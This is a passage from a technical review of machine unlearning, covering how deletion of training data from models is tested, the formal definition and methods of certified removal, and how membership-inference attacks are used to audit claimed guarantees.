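In TOFU, for example, the answers about fictional authors follow a predictable style, so even a model retrained without them predicts them fairly well, with a surprisal of about 0.5 to 2 nats. Surprisal was about 8 nats on comparable questions that no model had seen. The screen rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs, and a candidate could have passed only by forgetting far more than retraining would have required. In such cases, Yang and Yeung's procedure is meant to return "uncertified" rather than choose the least bad candidate.

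The researchers also found a way to recognise these cases without retraining. The tester gives the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt and measures how surprising the fact still is. If the evidence makes the fact easy to predict, the retained data probably imply it. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the real difference between the retrained and original models. But the tester first has to find the evidence, which would be difficult in a pretraining set of trillions of tokens.

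### Controls

Running the same test on a never-trained model can expose a false alarm, as it did with soft tokens. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) also tests a model that has had a routine update but no deletion. It scores models by how far they have moved on the forget set, as a share of the movement that exact retraining causes. The routine update changed this score, so a developer could mistake ordinary maintenance for progress in unlearning.

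The tester also needs models known to contain the information, to find out how often the test misses it. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) checked how well 12 common measures distinguished 30 models that had learned a set of TOFU facts from 30 that had not. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen model with the facts above a randomly chosen model without them, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, scored 0.79, meaning it put about one pair in five in the wrong order. The best measure scored 0.95 and the worst 0.71.

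Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, raised the best figure to 0.971 by testing the models' internal signals. They run the original model on a question but replace its signals at one layer with those of the unlearned model. If the original can still produce the answer, the unlearned model's signals must have carried it. They compare the loss of accuracy with the loss caused by signals from a retrained model, so the method requires the weights of all three models. Another internal measure, which compares the overall pattern of the signals, scored only 0.648, lower than every output measure they tried, so access to the internals doesn't guarantee a good test.

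Even the 0.971 result comes from models that had either learned the facts openly or never seen them. Yang and Yeung's screen did about as well on that kind of comparison but missed most of the models in which the information had been suppressed. A panel of known-answer models should therefore include some that hide the information in different ways, such as Deeb and Roger's model with the frozen layers.

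**Held-out phrasings** are question wordings that the developer did not use during unlearning. They should cover several formats, including written answers. Once a developer has tuned a method against them, they are no longer held out. Yang and Yeung scored their final set of templates only once. They plan to publish a cryptographic hash of it, a kind of fingerprint that lets others confirm later that nobody changed the questions.

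Finally, testers should **limit the information** that the attack supplies. Feng and colleagues propose that each evaluation should state an "injection budget", although they admit that nobody can precisely measure how much a prompt or a round of training adds. For ordinary prompts, one rough guide is the length of the answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. If a 20-token prompt produces a 50-token answer, the ratio is 2.5, and the prompt is too short to have spelled the answer out. Feng and colleagues treat a high ratio as strong evidence that the model has memorized the text, but a low one as inconclusive. Token counts don't work for soft tokens, and for further training the best safeguard is still to test on independent facts.

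All these controls are easiest to build for small models and invented facts. Yang and Yeung's largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, and both studies of measures on TOFU used a Llama model with about one billion. Researchers had also added the facts after pretraining, and Deeb and Roger found that facts added then are the easiest to remove. The bilingual model avoided that problem because it learned Korean in its original training, but it was even smaller. Nobody has a copy of a frontier model that went through the same pretraining without the hazardous material, so a developer who quotes a test's error rate is relying on measurements from much smaller models.

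## What a formal guarantee of deletion says

Even if every attack tried so far has failed, an untried one might succeed. Certified unlearning avoids this problem with a theorem about the removal procedure that applies to every attack. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, contains a definition that much later work has adopted. They adapted it from differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a statistic or a model that an observer can learn very little about whether any one person's record was in the data.

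### The definition, term by term

Call the training procedure A, the training data D and the forget set F. The removal procedure M takes the original model A(D), the data and the forget set, and produces the unlearned model. It meets the guarantee if both of these lines hold for every dataset, every permitted forget set and every set S of possible models:

$$P\big(M(A(D),D,F)\in S\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus F)\in S\big)+\delta$$

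$$P\big(A(D\setminus F)\in S\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(A(D),D,F)\in S\big)+\delta$$

Guo and colleagues state this for one deleted record, and later papers extend it to many.

The set S can represent any yes-or-no test, and it contains all possible models that pass that test. These might be the models that complete a certain sentence correctly, or the models that recover a fact after an hour of fine-tuning. The first line limits how much more often unlearned models can pass than retrained ones. The second limits how much less often they can pass, so it also rules out a model that conspicuously lacks information about the removed material.

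The factor e^ε is the largest allowed ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is an extra allowance. Suppose an attack extracts a certain phone number from retrained models once in a million tries, by luck. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it can succeed against unlearned models at most 2.7 times in a million. A δ of 0.00001 raises that limit by ten in a million, so for rare leaks δ can matter more than ε.

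The definition also limits how well anyone can tell the two kinds of model apart. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and hands a tester either an unlearned or a retrained model. The tester says "unlearned" for a share a of the unlearned models and a share b of the retrained ones, so the accuracy q is (a + 1 − b)/2. With δ = 0, the definition requires a ≤ e^ε b and 1 − b ≤ e^ε (1 − a). Adding these shows that the accuracy can be at most e^ε times the error rate, 1 − q, which gives

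$$q\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, barely better than guessing. It is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.3% for ε = 5.

This limit holds however the tester reaches an answer, even with unlimited computing power or an attack that nobody has invented yet. No amount of red-teaming can provide that guarantee. However, *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) says that the guarantee concerns tests that operate on the unlearned model, so it doesn't cover someone who also has the original.

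The probabilities come from the randomness in training and removal, so ε and δ describe a procedure rather than the file of weights it produces. Two companies could hold identical files, one produced by a certified procedure and the other by a program that always returns that file, and nobody could tell which was which by inspecting the weights.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the model is useful. Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that a developer could satisfy it by drawing the weights at random in both training and removal.

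### Exact deletion by sharding

When ε and δ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning (*The Unseen Threat*, 2026). SISA, a sharding method by Bourtoule and colleagues, achieves this by retraining only the affected shards (He, Yang and Chang, *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, 2025).

Suppose training on a million records takes 1,000 hours of computing, and computing time is proportional to the number of records. A developer who splits the data into 20 shards trains 20 models on 50,000 records each. If one person withdraws, the developer retrains one model in 50 hours.

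The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If ten people withdraw and their records are scattered at random, the expected number of affected shards is 20 × (1 − 0.95^10), or about 8, and retraining takes about 400 hours. With 50 people it takes about 920. A novel that thousands of web pages quote would probably be in every shard, so sharding would save no retraining time.

Sharding can also reduce accuracy because it fragments the data, as Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training*. If a fact appears in 20 documents, each of the 20 models would train on about one of them.

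### Certified removal from a convex model

Guo and colleagues' own method is for models such as logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of an input's features. Its loss is convex, and adding a penalty on large weights gives it exactly one lowest point. Retraining can therefore lead to only one set of weights, which the removal procedure can approximate.

It does so in one corrective step. At the lowest point, the pulls that the training records exert on the weights cancel out. Without one record, they no longer balance. If g is the removed record's gradient and H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining records, the corrected weights are

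$$w^{-}=w^{*}+H^{-1}g$$

If a model's only weight estimates the average of 2, 4 and 9, the weight is 5. With a squared-error loss, the gradient from the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the curvature from the other two numbers is 2. The step that deletes the 9 moves the weight by −4/2, to 3, which is the average of 2 and 4. For squared error the step is always exact, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step ends close to the retrained weights, where the loss on the remaining data still has a small slope.

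Guo and colleagues prove a limit on that remaining slope:

$$\lVert\nabla L(w^{-})\rVert\le r=\frac{4\gamma C^{2}}{\lambda^{2}(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of records, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, C caps the gradient of any one record, and γ limits how fast the curvature can change. For logistic regression with suitably scaled inputs, C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the limit is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With a million records and λ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.01.

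Even a small trace of a deleted record can reveal that the model trained on it. Suppose one record has a feature that no other record has. A linear model gives that feature a non-zero weight only if it trained on the record. If removal shrinks the weight to 0.0001, anyone who reads the weight can still tell that the record was in the training data.

The developer therefore has to hide the remainder with noise, and has to do so before any deletion request arrives. During the original training, it adds a random tilt, b·w, to the loss. This shifts the lowest point in a direction that nobody else knows. After a removal, an observer can't tell whether a small remaining slope comes from the deleted record or from a slightly different tilt. If each component of b is Gaussian noise with standard deviation cr/ε, the procedure satisfies the definition with

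$$\delta=1.5\,e^{-c^{2}/2}$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so the example above needs noise of about 0.044 to cover one removal. The limits on the slope add up over successive removals, so noise of about 4.4 would cover a hundred. Once the total exceeds what the noise covers, the developer has to retrain. Guo and colleagues calculate a tighter limit from the data, which allows several orders of magnitude more removals. Unusual records add more to the total than typical ones, because they have more influence on the weights.

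The theorem assumes that training found the exact lowest point. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of indoor images, some slope remained after the corrective step even after long training, so the noise was still necessary.

### Why deep networks are harder

The loss surface of a deep network has many valleys, and two retraining runs can end in different ones, so a corrective step has no single target. The curvature is also impractical to store because it requires a table with a row and a column for every weight. That table has 400 million entries for a network with 20,000 weights and about 6 × 10^19 for a language model with 8 billion.

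A developer can run a method designed for convex models on a deep network, but the proof no longer applies. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did this with a curvature-based method on an image classifier, then used attacks to show that the true ε was at least 142.5. At that value, the allowed ratio between the two probabilities has 62 digits.

Methods for deep networks mostly limit the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, then add enough noise to cover it. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the standard formula. If the two sets of weights are at most Δ apart, each weight needs Gaussian noise with standard deviation

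$$\sigma\ge\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 4.8Δ. The crudest way to limit the distance between two weight vectors is to shrink any vector longer than some length C₀ down to that length. The two vectors are then at most 2C₀ apart, so the noise on every weight has to be almost ten times C₀, the maximum length of the whole vector. That much noise would erase nearly everything the network had learned.

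Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, spread the noise over many training steps. They shrink the original weights once to length C₀, then repeat

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\big(\text{clip}(\nabla L_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big)+\text{noise}$$

The gradient ∇L_t comes only from the retain set, and clipping caps its length at C₁. Suppose the procedure is run once from the original model and once from a retrained one. Each gradient update can increase the distance between the two models by at most 2ηC₁, and the noise added at each step masks part of that distance. This bound holds for any loss surface, so the proof doesn't require the loss to be convex or smooth. After fewer than 100 such steps, the developer repairs the damage to the model with ordinary training on the retain set, which can't weaken the guarantee because it doesn't use the forget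 set.

Mu and Klabjan go back in time instead. Their developer saves checkpoints during training. To delete m of n records, it loads the checkpoint from K steps before the end, trains for K steps on the retained records and adds noise to the result. If m is much smaller than n, their formula for the noise is approximately

$$\sigma\approx\frac{2mG\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\varepsilon}\Big[(1+\eta L)^{T}-(1+\eta L)^{K}\Big]$$

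T is the number of steps in the original training, G is the upper limit on the size of the gradients, and L is the upper limit on how quickly they change. Rewinding to the start (K = T) is full retraining and needs no noise, but the required noise can fall slowly as K increases. If ηL is 0.01 and T is 1,000, repeating the last 900 steps still requires 63% as much noise as repeating none.

### Model sizes and losses in accuracy

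The table gives the main results from these three papers. An epoch is one pass through the training data. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Paper | What the method unlearns | ε and δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Linear classifiers that use features from a public image network | 1 and 10⁻⁴ | 83.3% accuracy, down from 88.6%, with room for over 10,000 removals |
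| Koloskova and colleagues | An image network with 20,000 weights | 1 and 10⁻⁵ | 50% accuracy in 23 epochs; retraining took 30 |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Three layers on top of a public image network | 1 and 10⁻⁵ | 60% accuracy on 100 classes in 32 epochs; retraining took 34 |
| Mu and Klabjan | ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights | Fixed noise of 0.01 per weight | AUC of 0.95, down from 0.98 |

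Removing data instead of retraining saves the most time with linear classifiers. Guo and colleagues removed data from theirs in about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. In Koloskova and colleagues' small network, the saving was largest at low accuracy. Their method needed half as many epochs as retraining to reach 30% accuracy, but only about a quarter fewer to reach 50%, which is still poor for this dataset.

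Mu and Klabjan tested the largest network, but their experiment matched their theorem less closely. The theorem covers training in which every step uses the whole dataset, while the experiment used batches. They also estimated G and L by sampling, so the noise could be too small if the true values are higher.

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), Dolgova and Stich tried Koloskova and colleagues' noisy training on a small vision transformer, the same broad type of network as a language model. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further steps of ordinary training.

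They also found a basic conflict between guarantees of this kind and the goal of being faster than retraining. The proof covers any starting point, including a network with random weights. Suppose the procedure misses its accuracy target 1% of the time when it starts from a trained model. With ε = 1, it can then miss the target at most about 2.7% of the time when it starts from random weights. The procedure would therefore be a way of training from scratch, so it couldn't be faster than the fastest retraining. If this is right, Koloskova and colleagues' savings probably came from using a retraining baseline that was slower than it needed to be.

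Dolgova and Stich replace the worst-case distance with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time. When they removed one of ten image classes, test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% after retraining. The removal took less than a minute, while retraining took 46 minutes.

The certificate now depends on the estimate, which came from ten pairs of training runs. Even if the developer uses the largest of the ten measured distances as its estimate, at 95% confidence it can't rule out that about a quarter of future runs would exceed that distance. This guarantee is far weaker than a δ of 0.00001 suggests. Training the ten pairs also takes much more computing time than one retraining, so the method saves time only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many similar requests.

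*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows how to reduce the noise without weakening the guarantee. Many methods add enough noise to hide any record in any dataset, as differential privacy requires, but unlearning only has to hide the removed records. Suppose a company publishes its median salary, and salaries can be anything up to 1,000,000. In the worst case, one record can move the median by 500,000. But if the retained salaries closest to the middle are 39,000, 40,000 and 41,000, adding one record can move it by at most 500, so the noise can be a thousand times smaller. Heinzler and colleagues prove that less noise is enough for several standard statistical problems, but leave open how to calculate the smaller limit efficiently.

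Another approach limits the difference in outputs instead of weights. *The Unseen Threat* calls this more tractable for complex models, and Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) use it in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*. For each example, they compare the distribution of a model's scores after unlearning with the distribution after retraining, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Their theorem gives an upper limit of about 0.10 under simplifying assumptions, including that the scores follow a bell curve. The measured value was about 0.11, so at least one assumption didn't quite hold. This kind of guarantee also doesn't cover relearning, because two models with similar scores can have very different weights.

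### The distance to large language models

None of these results certifies the removal of pretraining data from a large language model. The largest network in the table is about 700 times smaller than an 8-billion-weight model, which is small by current standards. Size matters because every weight receives noise. Dolgova and Stich note that the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With the same noise on each weight, the total would be about 630 times longer in an 8-billion-weight model than in Koloskova and colleagues' 20,000-weight network. Koloskova and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

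Certified removal works for small components built on top of a language model. Guo and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model trained on public text, to turn film reviews into features, then trained a linear classifier on those features to judge whether each review was positive. They could remove a review from the classifier in 0.07 seconds. They left RoBERTa unchanged because it had not been trained on the reviews as private data. A company that keeps its customers' records out of the main model could use the same design, but it does not help remove a book that the main model was pretrained on.

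If the main model learns from private data, the developer can train it with differential privacy from the start. Such a model already meets the unlearning definition and needs no update after a deletion. But the noise added during training usually lowers accuracy a lot, especially if the guarantee has to cover many deletions. In one of Koloskova and colleagues' experiments, a component trained this way never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with the very weak guarantee of ε = 50.

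### What a valid certificate leaves open

The definition takes the forget set as given. If a developer lists only three of the four documents that contain someone's address, it can obtain a perfect certificate for those three while the model retains the address. The certificate also doesn't cover copies in the retain set or facts that the retained data imply, since a retrained model would learn those too.

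A certificate also doesn't protect against an attacker who compares the model before and after deletion. Mu and Klabjan tested this on their face data. A membership attack using only a perfectly retrained model had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. An attack that compared the retrained model with the original had an AUC of 0.81.

Deleting one person's data can harm others who never asked for deletion. Cohen and colleagues showed that removing one person's value from a median can expose someone else's. They also proved that this can happen even when the original statistic was safe to publish. Suppose each person in a dataset has a number. A company counts how many people have each number, then publishes how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One person's record changes this total by at most one, so adding a little noise protects everyone.

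Now an attacker adds three records under the number 7. That number then has three or four records, depending on whether its real owner is in the data, and neither count adds to the total. The attacker then deletes two of its three records. This leaves one or two records under the number, so the total rises by one only if the owner is in the data. If the company adds noise to each total, the attacker can ask about many groups of people and combine the answers.

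Perfect retraining produces exactly these totals, so the attack works even when ε is zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the attack is possible under every definition that retraining satisfies, including Guo and colleagues'. They propose also requiring that someone who sees the first result and then makes deletion requests learn nothing more about the remaining people than the first result and the deleted records already reveal. Some existing unlearning methods meet this requirement. Several older definitions also prevent the attack, but are so strict that they rule out publishing an exact sum.

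The proof covers an algorithm, which the developer's program may not implement correctly. If the program loads an old file that still contains the deleted records, or always generates the same "random" noise, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that run. The certificate also assumes that the provider ran the procedure.

Finally, a valid certificate can be almost meaningless if its ε is large. With ε = 10, a test could tell unlearned models from retrained ones with 99.995% accuracy. Sarmasarkar and colleagues included settings with ε as high as 100,000 in their audit of certified methods. A regulator could choose the highest test accuracy it will tolerate, q, and require ε to be at most ln(q/(1 − q)). For 60% accuracy, that limit is about 0.4. In the standard formula, the noise is proportional to 1/ε, so a developer that now certifies at ε = 1 would need about two and a half times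 as much noise to meet it.

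## Using attacks to check a claimed guarantee

A proof of deletion applies to a real model only if the proof's assumptions hold and the developer's program does what the theorem describes. Attacks can check this. The proof puts an upper limit on ε, and an attack that can tell unlearned models from retrained ones puts a lower limit on it. If the proof applies, the true value lies between the two. If a developer claims that ε is at most 1 and an attack shows that it is at least 4, the claim is wrong.

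### From success rates to a lower bound

Suppose a developer deletes a photograph, and a tester has a membership test that examines a model and reports either "deleted" or "never used". The tester runs it on many unlearned models and many retrained ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unlearned models for which the test correctly reports "deleted". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models for which it wrongly reports the same thing. Certified unlearning limits how much more often any test can give a particular answer on unlearned models than on retrained ones, so

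$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If the test catches 50% of deletions with a 1% false alarm rate, and δ is tiny, then ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A developer who claims ε = 1 is promising that no test with a 1% false alarm rate will catch more than about 2.7% of deletions.

The guarantee works in both directions, which gives a second formula:

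$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}}$$

The second formula helps when a test rarely misses a deletion but raises many false alarms. With a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 50%, the first formula gives 0.7, while the second gives 3.9. The tester can use the larger result.

A weak attack provides almost no evidence about the true ε, because it only gives a lower bound. If the attack catches 1.2% of deletions with 1% false alarms, the lower bound on ε is 0.18, but the true value could be 0.2, 5 or infinite. A test that ignores the model and flips a coin gives a lower bound of zero, even if the developer has deleted nothing.

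These figures treat the measured rates as exact. If the 50% and 1% came from 100 models of each kind, the tester could be 95% confident only that ε is at least 2.0. With 1,000 models of each kind, the bound would be about 3.2. The sample size limits the bound even when the test makes no errors. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that ten error-free runs gave a bound of zero by this method, and that 200,000 test samples could not raise it above about 10.2.

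### Guessing which data the developer deleted

Sarmasarkar and colleagues' own auditor gets more evidence from each run by making many guesses about the same model. They set aside a pool of data and divide it into batches. In each run, they choose half of the batches at random, train a model on those batches and the retain set, then apply unlearning to the same batches. The auditor queries the resulting model and guesses which batches were learned and then unlearned, and which were never used. It can skip a batch when the evidence is unclear.

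The auditor first does practice runs in which it knows whether each example was deleted or never used. For each example, it records how confident the unlearned model tends to be in each case. It then compares the audited model's confidence with both patterns.

To see how correct guesses limit ε, suppose there are six batches. A model that unlearned batches 1, 2 and 3 should look much like one that unlearned 4, 5 and 6, because both should resemble a model retrained without any of them. If each is within ε of the retrained model, with δ = 0, they are within 2ε of each other. When N selections are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one is then at most

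$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{e^{2\varepsilon}+N-1}$$

There are 20 ways to choose three batches from six, so a random guess is right 5% of the time. With ε = 1, no auditor could be right more than 28% of the time, so one that was reliably right more often would refute the claim.

To audit heuristic methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used a pool of 4,500 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, and made each photograph its own batch. They also used the lines of 33 speaking roles from Shakespeare, cut into 400 pieces. The auditor had 50 practice runs and 10 real ones. The table gives the lower bounds on ε when the researchers chose the photographs at random.

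| Heuristic method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Alternating the two | About 100 | 0.17 to 14.4, depending on settings |
| Curvature-based correction | 142.5 | 4.2 |

The bounds often exceeded 50 or 60 on the photographs, but none did on Shakespeare. The two certified methods, tested only on CIFAR-100, gave very small bounds. The bound for Koloskova and colleagues' noisy training was about zero at every setting. The bounds for Mu and Klabjan's rewinding method were also too small to contradict its guarantee.

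A bound of 80 is large partly because it covers the deletion of 2,250 photographs at once, and small leaks add up. By the auditor's formula, it corresponds to correct guesses on roughly two-thirds of 3,000 photographs, where chance would give half. That is strong evidence that the unlearned models differ from retrained ones, but it does not mean that anyone can tell with near certainty whether the developer deleted a particular photograph.

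### Why a small bound is weak evidence

The contrast between certified and heuristic methods is less clear than it appears from the numbers, because the two groups were tested differently. For the certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the photographs into six batches of 750. This was reasonable because these methods leak so little about any one photograph that the auditor needed large batches to have a chance of detecting a leak. But with six batches and 100 runs, even perfect guesses would have shown only that ε was at least about 3.2. The audit of noisy training therefore could not have refuted the claims of ε = 10 and ε = 100,000, however badly the method had failed. It could have refuted the claim of ε = 1, so its failure to do so is more informative.

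Changing the batches has a similar effect on a heuristic method. Gradient ascent scored as high as 90 with single photographs, but at most 1.3 with nine batches of 500.

Methods without a valid proof can also get small bounds. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran the noisy training with far less noise than its theorem requires, and one version of their auditor still found a bound of only 0.11 just after the first step. On Shakespeare, gradient ascent, which has no proof, got a bound of 0.17. We can't tell from the bound alone whether gradient ascent unlearned the text well or the auditor missed what remained.

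A model that has learned very little also has little to leak. Adding more noise to the curvature-based method lowered its bound from 142.5 to 0.20, but accuracy on new images fell from 51% to 19%. The model used to test rewinding was only about 4% accurate even before unlearning, because the theorem requires a slow form of training. The small bound for rewinding is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on a useful model.

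A large bound is much more informative. If it exceeds the claimed ε, then an assumption of the proof has failed, the program has a bug, or the bound is wrong by chance, which can happen in up to 5% of audits. For the curvature-based method, the cause was the failed assumption that the loss is convex.

The main audit still has a gap because it assumes that δ is zero, while most certificates allow a small positive δ. A procedure that deletes nothing in one of every million runs could satisfy a certificate with δ = 0.000001 but violate every certificate with δ = 0. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derived a version of the audit for positive δ, but with 4,500 batches it becomes useless even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

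They also tested simpler problems, where they could analyse the unlearning mathematically, to find out how much an audit misses. One method clips the trained weights of a linear model and adds noise. When the certified upper bound on ε was 10, the attack gave a lower bound of only about 2.5, even though this was a favourable case. Some of that gap may arise because the proof overestimates ε, and some because the attack is weak.

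Each cycle of training and unlearning took 45 minutes to an hour on one graphics processor, and the whole study took about two weeks. The image networks were tiny by current standards. Repeating the same audit on a large language model would mean pretraining it dozens of times, which takes far more computation than the single retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

### What stronger membership tests changed

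An audit's lower bound depends on the quality of its membership test, and for years unlearning researchers used poor tests. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this mattered. Most earlier studies used what the paper calls a population attack, which applies the same rule to every example. For instance, it might guess "deleted" whenever the model is more than 80% confident about an image. This rule would wrongly label an ordinary cat photograph as deleted if the model had never seen it but was 99% confident about it. It would also miss a strange photograph that the model had learned and unlearned if the model was only 60% confident about it.

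Hayes and colleagues instead built a separate rule for each example. The attacker trains many models, some that learn and then unlearn the example and others that never see it. If models that never saw the strange photograph usually give it 30% confidence, then 60% is a clear sign that a model was trained on it. This stronger attack reduced or removed the protection that many heuristic methods had appeared to offer, on both image classifiers and a language model. For two leading methods, unlearning also made more than half of the retained examples easier to identify as training data.

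A year later, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that this attack had also underestimated leakage, mainly because researchers had tried it on randomly chosen examples. Most images in a typical dataset leave little trace, so an average over random ones hides the few that leave a lot. Naderloui's team instead deleted a mix of images that the original model had memorized strongly and images it had barely memorized. They tested Scrub, a heuristic method that trains the model to diverge from its old answers on the forget set.

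| Attack on Scrub (CIFAR-10 images) | Deleted images caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Per-example attack, random images from one class | 1.13% |
| Same attack, strongly memorized images | 8.6% |
| Naderloui and colleagues' attack, strongly memorized images | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement came from choosing better targets. These tests compare two kinds of unlearned model, one from which the image was deleted and one that was never trained on it, so the logarithm of the ratio is a lower bound on 2ε, as in the batch-guessing audit. If we take δ as zero and ignore sampling error, the lower bound on ε rises from about 0.06 to 1.2. A tester who stopped after the first attack could have mistaken Scrub for a nearly perfect method.

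The attack's success also depends on which images are deleted together. When the developer used a version of gradient ascent to delete only strongly memorized images, the attack detected 6% of them. It detected 23% when the developer deleted them alongside weakly memorized ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over a mixed group only partly removes the strongly memorized images. A real batch of deletion requests would probably be mixed too.

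They also tested whether unlearned models could be told apart from retrained ones, which is the comparison in the definition of ε. This can give a very different answer. For one method, which prunes the smallest weights and then trains on the retain set, the attack caught only 1.4% of deleted images when distinguishing them from images the model had never seen, but 23.3% when comparing unlearned models with retrained ones. The second figure implies an ε of at least about 3.1, before accounting for sampling error. Pruning had hidden which images were deleted, but the model still clearly differed from a retrained one. Its accuracy on strongly memorized images it was supposed to keep was 45%, compared with 96% after retraining.

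Averages can hide this kind of leakage even when the attack is good. In one result from *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026), an attack had an AUC of only 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing, but it still identified about 15% of deleted items with a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 1% of them for guessing. Reporting only the AUC would make the unlearning method look much safer.

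All these attacks require a lot of computation. Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 extra models for each main experiment. In *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that checking a deletion this way can take more computation than retraining, and that a yes-or-no answer is poorly suited to partial unlearning. They add that attacks requiring less computation often mistake easy, unseen examples for training data. They instead place each example on a scale from fully retained to fully unlearned, using the original model and as few as one model that never saw the example. This score could help a developer find examples that need more work, but it can't be used to refute a certificate because it is not a lower bound on ε.

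### Turning attacks into a single score

The 2023 competition that required 512 unlearned models from each entrant was an early attempt to estimate ε at scale. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that nearly 1,200 teams took part. The organisers attacked each deleted example separately, measured how well the attacks distinguished the unlearned models from the retrained ones, and converted the error rates into an estimate of ε for that example. They then combined the estimates into a forgetting score and adjusted it for the model's accuracy.

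Even with 512 models of each kind, an attack that made no errors would let the tester say with 95% confidence only that ε was at least about 4.9. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the leading entries kept the same ranking under several variations of the scoring, and that the best entries beat existing methods. This makes the score useful for choosing between methods, but a ranking can be stable even if every attack behind it is too weak to show how large ε is.

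Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, consider it too slow to build attacks for every deleted example. They propose a faster score based on a game from cryptography. A developer divides some data into a retain set, a forget set and an equally large test set that the model never sees. After unlearning, an attacker receives an item from either the forget set or the test set and guesses which set it came from. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "forget set" for items from the forget set and for items from the test set. The score is 1 minus the advantage of the best possible attacker.

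Some images look like training data to an attacker even if no model has trained on them. If these fell in the forget set, a retrained model would seem to leak. Tu and colleagues prevent this by averaging over every possible split of the images into forget and test sets, so that each image appears in both sets equally often and the bias cancels out. A retrained model then scores exactly 1. In practice, they run the game once, swap the two sets, run it again and average the results, and a retrained model still scores exactly 1.

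They also prove that a certified method must score at least

$$\frac{4(1-\delta)}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}-1$$

With δ close to zero, the theorem guarantees a score of at least 0.90 for ε = 0.1 and 0.08 for ε = 1. When ε is above about 1.1, the minimum is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A high score also does not prove that ε is small.

A high score does not prove the guarantee, for two reasons. First, the theorem refers to the best possible attacker, but Tu and colleagues had to use a handful of existing attacks. With those attacks, a model that had not unlearned anything scored 0.587, which they attribute partly to the attacks being too weak. The best heuristic method scored 0.888 and retraining scored 0.993. Second, the score is an average. If an attacker can identify 1% of the deleted items with no false alarms but learns nothing about the rest, its advantage is only 0.01, so the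 method scores 0.99. Yet if δ is less than 0.01, the lower-bound formula for ε divides a positive number by zero, so no finite ε is large enough.

### When an attack measures something else

*Lethe* (D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget a connection, such as a friendship in a social network. It compares 15 unlearning methods on networks of products, academic papers and images. On a network of photography products, a general-purpose membership attack had an AUC of only 0.526 against the original model, before any unlearning. Since the attack could barely detect connections that were still there, its failure after unlearning was no evidence of deletion. An attack designed for connections separated the methods much better, with AUCs from 0.597 to 0.867 among those that left the model usable.

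D'Angelo and colleagues advise practitioners to treat a low attack score as "an empirical signal rather than a privacy certificate". A low score means that one kind of attacker, with a specified level of access, could not recover the deleted connections. The result also depends on which connections are tested. Another attack did much better on connections in the outer parts of a network than on those in densely connected areas, where many other paths carry similar information.

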